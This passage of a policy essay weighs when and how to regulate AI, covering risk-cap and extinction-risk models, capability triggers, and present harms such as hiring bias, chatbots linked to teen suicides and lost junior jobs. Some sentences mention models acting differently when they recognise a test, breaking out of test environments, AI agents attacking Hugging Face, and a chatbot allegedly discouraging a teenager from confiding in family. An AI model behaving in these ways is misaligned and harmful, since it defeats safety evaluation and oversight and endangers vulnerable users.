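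Among the policies that do equally well in the worst case, this is also the only one the regulator would never want to abandon later, so it doesn't depend on her keeping a promise. A cap can buy time for safety research or new institutions to reduce the danger, and the result still holds when the model includes this effect.

Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say how low the cap should be or how anyone would enforce it. They write that the 2023 call for a pause seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. That version of the paper is dated 2 June 2026, about six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The break-in shows how quickly such a judgement can become outdated, though it doesn't prove them wrong about 2023.

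In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) explain why they prefer a hard limit to a tax. In their model, a company learns privately as it develops a technology. The danger is "weak optimism", where the company hears no bad news and becomes just hopeful enough to continue when society, with the same information, would want it to stop. This is most likely when the harms are rare and extreme, because everything looks fine until one happens. A steady tax on development may fail to stop such a company, and in the worst case society's losses have no limit. The best policy in the model is a fixed fee, then no further tax up to a quota that the company may not exceed. Below the quota, the company can respond freely to what it learns, and if bad news makes it stop early, the regulator would want it to stop too.

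### How much risk is worth taking?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) leaves out learning and asks when the benefits of AI would justify a risk of human extinction. In his simpler model, each year of AI use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. Another year of AI therefore costs 6% of a year's consumption (1% × 6) and brings a gain of 10%, so it is worth continuing. If the yearly risk is 2%, the cost rises to 12% and people should stop immediately.

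As people become richer, an extra year of life becomes worth more to them relative to extra money. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly additional money loses its value. If risk aversion is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

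In a second model the risk comes all at once, when people adopt AI. These are the largest chances of extinction that would be worth accepting:

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because they don't lose value as extra money does. A society that expects AI to cure major diseases should therefore accept much more danger than one that expects it only to make people richer. Many people will find 29% appalling, partly because Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse.

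He also leaves out safety spending and delay, which are central to the question of timing. Suppose the acceptable risk is 4.9%, the risk today is 8%, and two more years of research would reduce it to 4%. A society that had to decide today would have to refuse, but if it could wait for the research, it should probably do so and then go ahead. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *The AI Dilemma*, extends the model to allow a pause. Its author corrected an error in the code in August 2025 and found that pausing was the best choice in some cases, which shows that such results can depend on a few lines of code.

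In each of these models, one planner or regulator with no political motives controls the pace. None includes a rival country, so they can't be used to assess Treasury Secretary Bessent's objection that China won't pause. They support gradual adoption and limits that change with the evidence, but they are much weaker support for any particular speed.

### Rules that can change

Collingridge himself advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct. In the two-year example, the revisable rule comes out 2.25 units better than the permanent one, even though the two are identical in the first year.

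A sunset clause is the simplest way to make a law revisable, but it works only if somebody reconsiders the law. Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then kept extending them until March 2020. By contrast, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute, despite having supporters in both parties, and Congress didn't revive it until November.

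An accidental lapse can be worse than having no sunset clause. Suppose the rule in the example ends after one year unless research has confirmed the danger. When *r* is 0.3, its expected cost rises from 7.75 to 12.25, compared with 10 for a permanent rule, because half the time the research is inconclusive and the protection ends anyway. A law against a potentially catastrophic danger might instead continue until a named public body reports that it is no longer necessary, with a compulsory vote on that report. Automatic expiry makes more sense for a costly rule against a minor danger.

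Legislators can also tie duties to test results. A test measures what a model can do, while a computing threshold selects models by how much computation was used to train them. A law could list a few dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon or escaping from an isolated computer, and impose stricter duties on the developer of any model that showed one. Developers would know in advance what would trigger the stricter duties, and would not face them for models without those abilities.

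The companies' policies contain two features worth copying. One is an early warning threshold, set below the level the company considers critical so that people have time to prepare. Bommasani and colleagues describe how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed such a threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. The other is treating an unclear test result as a reason for caution, as several developers did when they added safeguards that year. That is sensible when tests are unreliable and the possible harm is severe.

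A trigger based on test scores can fail because models can behave differently when they recognise a test. A developer that runs its own tests also has little reason to search hard for an ability that would bring it more duties. An evaluator the company didn't choose would help. A second trigger based on incidents would also help, because a model breaking out of its test environment is evidence of its abilities, whatever it scored.

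Triggers should relax rules as well as tighten them. If several generations of models pass a test and incident reports reveal nothing serious, the regulator could make audits less frequent or exempt a class of models. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it, so they could not correct a threshold that proved too high. Bommasani and colleagues recommend letting policymakers change the threshold and replace the measure behind it, in case computing power stops being a good guide to danger.

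The regulator still has to interpret the results. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 model, the quota should change only when the regulator's own beliefs change, which they take as an argument for expertise in government. A regulator without staff who can judge a test will either leave the quota unchanged or change it when the companies say so.

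## Should harms that exist today come first?

Some of AI's best-known critics say that AI companies are hurting people now, that lawmakers know roughly what to do about it, and that talk of extinction lets the companies avoid blame. They reject a common assumption in debates about when to regulate AI, that most of the harm lies ahead.

### The case for starting with the present

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied within three days to the pause letter of March 2023, which cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, "Stochastic Parrots". Their statement, on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, lists three harms the letter didn't address: AI companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data on a vast scale, their products were flooding the world with synthetic media, and power was becoming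 concentrated among very few people.

The four wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists whose work the companies had used, and moderators who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's outputs. They argued that describing AI as a powerful mind encourages people to blame the machine when its builders are responsible. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

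The AI Now Institute has since developed the political side of the argument. In "AI's False Gods", the opening chapter of *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) first criticise the "mythology" of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In October 2026 the institute co-hosted a People's AI Assembly in New York, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani argued that public officials should hold AI companies accountable.

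AI Now doesn't dismiss safety, though. According to a November entry in the AI Now Institute's list of its press coverage, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguishes real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and recommends established methods of risk assessment. Her colleague Boyan Milanov has blamed AI's "rogue behavior" on companies that failed to follow standard cybersecurity practice. On this view, the attack on Hugging Face was a present harm with a familiar cause, a company's carelessness. I think this is the best version of the argument because it doesn't depend on believing that AI agents are harmless.

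The argument also depends on firm evidence for present harms and known remedies for them, and some harms meet these conditions better than others.

### Hiring and lending

When a New York State Senate committee held a hearing on AI in January 2026, its chair, Kristen Gonzalez, began with harms that had already appeared. One of her examples, according to the New York State Senate (2026), was a class action against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 who says employers using Workday rejected him more than 100 times. In May 2025 a federal judge let his age claim proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. The lawsuit alone doesn't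 prove the harm, and Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

Experiments are better evidence that such software can discriminate. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington put names associated with Black and white men and women on more than 500 real CVs, then had three language models match the CVs to job descriptions. The models favoured the white-associated names in 85% of tests and the female-associated names in 11%. The study used openly available models rather than a product that an employer was known to be using, so it doesn't show how many people missed out on a job.

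We also need to compare the software with the recruiters it replaces. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies and found that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. A less biased program would be an improvement, but one with the same bias could be worse than the recruiters, because if a hundred employers use it, it may reject the same applicant at all of them.

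Lending is similar. Robert Bartlett and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Black and Latino mortgage borrowers in the United States paid over $450 million a year more in interest than equally risky borrowers from other groups. Algorithmic online lenders showed about the same gap as traditional lenders on one large class of mortgages, and in some years a smaller gap on another. The injustice is large and well measured, but it didn't begin with software, so the marginal risk from algorithms is less certain than the existence of discrimination.

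### Chatbots and children

Gonzalez also mentioned reports of chatbots driving vulnerable users towards self-harm. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot character on Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents say in a lawsuit that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him at length and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families, including Setzer's, so no court will decide what part the chatbot played in his death.

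The numbers measure how many people could be at risk but not how many have come to harm. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media, 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week, most of them presumably adults. Some of them would have been just as desperate without a chatbot, and some may have got help that they wouldn't have asked a person for.

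These figures don't show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides, but legislators don't have to wait for the answer. A product that encourages a child to hide suicidal thoughts from his parents is defective even if it comforts many others, and the fix is fairly clear. Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. Of the three harms, this one fits the critics' argument best.

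### The missing junior jobs

The most detailed figures concern young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, use payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up or do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall compares the two:

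1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

The 19% figure measures how far young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen behind the rest, not the share of those jobs that AI has destroyed. Older workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses. Companies have been hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but they haven't been dismissing more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them with it, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

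Critics proposed other causes as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). But young people's employment in the most and least exposed occupations diverged by about 18 percentage points, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes that gap. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, however, halves it to 9 points. With interest rates, education and remote work all included, the gap is 8 points and no longer statistically significant.

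It is hard to know which figure is closer to AI's effect. If something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted studies during the pandemic, the smaller one is. But AI may replace the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case allowing for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The payroll sample may also exaggerate the problem. From 2022 to 2024 it showed a gap of 13.2 points, while the Census Bureau's American Community Survey showed 2.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

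The main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring is remote work. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. AI can help with mostly the same jobs that people can do from home, so a study that looks only at AI may pick up the effect of remote work. High exposure to either one, analysed alone, predicts a fall of about 5 points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When both are included, the effect of remote work remains, while that of AI shrinks sharply and often disappears. Lambert and Schindler argue that managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who aren't in the office. The newsletter article *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT,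 which supports their case.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could on their payroll data, and exposure to AI still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They also found the gap in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Other research is split. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that several studies found similar effects on young workers in America and Britain. But Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) describes work by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower pay for new workers in jobs suited to remote work, and no consistent harm from exposure to AI. Lambert and Schindler's paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and they say it doesn't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

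For a legislator, the cause of the gap matters more than its size. If remote work caused it, a law against AI won't bring the jobs back. Even if AI did, it is still unclear what the law should do, because neither bias audits nor safety tests create jobs for 23-year-olds. A young applicant who never got an interview also can't tell whether AI is the reason, so she can't sue or testify as a bereaved parent can.

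### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out other harms?

Besides making a moral claim, critics of the pause letter made the factual claim that attention to catastrophe leaves less for everything else. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

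Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter. These are the differences between people who read the catastrophe headlines and people who read nothing:

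| Rating | Experiment | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capacity to cause immediate harm (1–5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
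| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of the 69 would pass by chance, so the researchers adjusted P upwards.

Catastrophe headlines didn't seem to distract people from immediate harms. Only one rating of those harms fell. In the second experiment, people thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, but the result just missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. Whatever they read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

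This is good evidence of how a few headlines affect a reader in the next few minutes, but little evidence of how several years of alarming news would. Rating scales also let people report worry about everything at once, while a committee that spends a morning on bioweapons can't spend it on hiring software. None of the participants was dividing up a budget or a legislative calendar. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, likewise concludes that the experiments don't settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

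In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find little sign that concern about extinction has distracted institutions from present harms. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute.) They point out that Governor Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes in the same season that he vetoed SB 1047. They think ChatGPT explains the rush of investment in AI better than warnings about extinction do. They also note that executives dominate the debate about AI as they did those about tobacco and energy, though in those industries they usually played the dangers down.

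California's record since then supports them. In the autumn of 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which covers catastrophic risks, and the law on companion chatbots within about two weeks of each other. Britain is the best counterexample. In February 2025, its government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. The government stressed crime and national security rather than extinction, so this doesn't prove that doomsday talk caused the change, but a public body with limited staff did drop one kind of harm to concentrate on another. A proper test would track hearings, staff and money across many governments, and there doesn't seem to be one.

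### Priority without crowding out

Suppose that worrying about catastrophe takes nothing away from present harms. Present harms might still deserve to come first.

One reason to put existing harms first is that deaths such as Adam Raine's have already happened, while a disaster that kills millions is a forecast. Some people think the disaster should still come first because it would be vastly larger, but the value of trying to prevent it also depends on how much the attempt would lower its chance. Suppose that spending $10 million on enforcing existing law would certainly save ten lives. Spending the same money on preventing a disaster that would kill ten million people would save ten lives on average if it lowered the chance of the disaster by one in a million. Someone who believes the reduction would be one in ten thousand expects to save a thousand lives, and someone who believes it would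 be one in a billion expects to save a hundredth of a life. Nobody can measure such small changes in probability, so the size of the disaster can't decide the question unless there is also some reason to think that a particular law would work.

The strongest reason not to put present harms ahead of catastrophic risks is that a catastrophe may be irreversible. A legislature that gets its hiring law wrong can fix it next year, but Swoboda and colleagues argue that if superintelligent AI does threaten human existence, people probably get only one chance to respond correctly. This argument depends on the threat being real, and it leaves out that present harms can also be permanent for the people who suffer them. A better law next year cannot help a child who has already died. Lambert and Schindler cite research showing that a bad start in the labour market can damage a whole cohort's prospects,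 which a later recovery may not repair.

Justice is another argument for putting present harms first. Most of the people whom AI harms now didn't choose to take part, and others collect the profits. Their claim is no weaker because somebody else faces a bigger danger, just as a driver who has injured a pedestrian can't refuse to pay because the money would do more good at a hospital. But their claim is largely against the company that harmed them, and a court can order that company to pay without taking engineers away from research on catastrophic risk. The future victims of a disaster would have claims too, and they would include many of the people who are badly off today.

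I think these arguments are good reasons to enforce and strengthen the law on present harms immediately, but much weaker reasons to postpone a frontier law until that work is finished. The order matters only when both jobs need the same scarce resource, such as the few officials who understand how the models work. *AGI and longtermist abstractions*, by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decisions, takes a similar position. It accepts that short-term and long-term risks are both serious and objects only to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives.

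### Which rules serve both aims?

Incident reporting is the obvious example of a measure that could address both kinds of harm, if legislators wrote it broadly enough. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose licences, want it. Voluntary counts already exist. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap between AI insiders* gives 362 documented incidents of harm or near-harm from AI in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. But AI use also grew, and the counts miss unpublicised incidents, so they can't show whether AI became more dangerous to use. A duty to report would help to show this.

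The existing duties are too narrow to do so. California's SB 53 defines critical safety incidents as events such as stolen model weights, loss of control or a catastrophe, so a teenager's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot probably wouldn't count. Written *Testimony* (2026) to the New York hearing makes the same criticism of that state's frontier legislation, which focuses on harms involving more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The testimony agrees that the state must regulate such crises but calls for controls on AI systems of all sizes.

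The two camps also agree that companies shouldn't mark their own work. In AI Now Institute's *Related Press*, Khlaaf calls it a conflict of interest to trust companies to report the risks of their own products, and Amodei wants independent evaluators inside Anthropic. Their auditors would need different skills, though. An auditor of a frontier model might test whether it can break into a computer. An auditor of a hiring tool compares how often it selects people from different groups:

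impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a tool passes 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, women pass at 0.6 times the rate of men. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a bias audit every year if software substantially helps them choose among candidates. Researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published audits. The other 373 weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software, and outsiders couldn't tell whether they were complying. This result counts against the claim that the remedies for present harms are known. The audit formula is simple, but employers can easily avoid using it by deciding that the law doesn't apply to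 them, and a frontier AI law with a similar gap would fail in the same way.

Whistleblower protection is the easiest measure for people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe to agree on. In 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements stopped staff from warning regulators about risks. Such agreements would hide a chatbot's effect on children as well as its help with a weapon. SB 53 mainly protects staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53 itself. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would cover reports of any substantial danger from AI to public health or safety. Disclosure of training data, which Gebru and her co-authors asked for, could also help both groups, since it may reveal a biased set of CVs or data about dangerous biology. But Swoboda and colleagues concede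 that removing bias and toxic language from the data might do nothing about existential risk.

In other cases, one law can't address both present harms and catastrophic risks. A company with $20 million in revenue might rank job applicants with a tool built on another company's model. It would have no duties under SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act, because it hasn't trained a large enough model. If the tool handles two million applications a year and wrongly rejects 1% of them, it makes 20,000 mistakes a year. The developer of the underlying model may have duties under those laws, but they concern catastrophes, not whether the tool marks women down. Anti-discrimination law still applies, and Colorado's rewritten AI law will entitle some rejected applicants to an explanation, but an applicant elsewhere may never learn that software was involved.

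A law on the uses of AI would also leave a gap. It would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them.

### Two worries and no law

A more cynical view, which some evidence supports, is that people raise each worry mainly to block laws about the other. Swoboda and colleagues recount that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and that he was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta opposed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophe. In 2025, after Clegg had left, it set up a political committee to fight state AI laws, whether or not they dealt with current problems. OpenAI may have done the reverse, raising future risks to avoid laws about current ones, if Myers West was right that it called for rules that spared its existing products.

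Newsom's position is less clear than it first appears. A year after objecting that SB 1047 ignored smaller systems, he vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. But he signed SB 53 and the chatbot law that same autumn, so he seems to dislike expensive rules rather than all rules.

Federal attempts to stop state laws fit the cynical view better. The ten-year ban that the Senate removed in July 2025 would have blocked most state AI laws of either kind. Utah's HB 286 combined public safety with child protection, and the White House still opposed the whole bill.

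None of this proves bad faith, because a person can honestly think that a frontier bill rests on speculation and that a hiring bill is badly drafted. Without settling anyone's motives, legislators can ask a company that says present harms should come first which bill on those harms it will support. If the company says that only catastrophe justifies a law, they can ask for its amendments to the FRONTIER Act.
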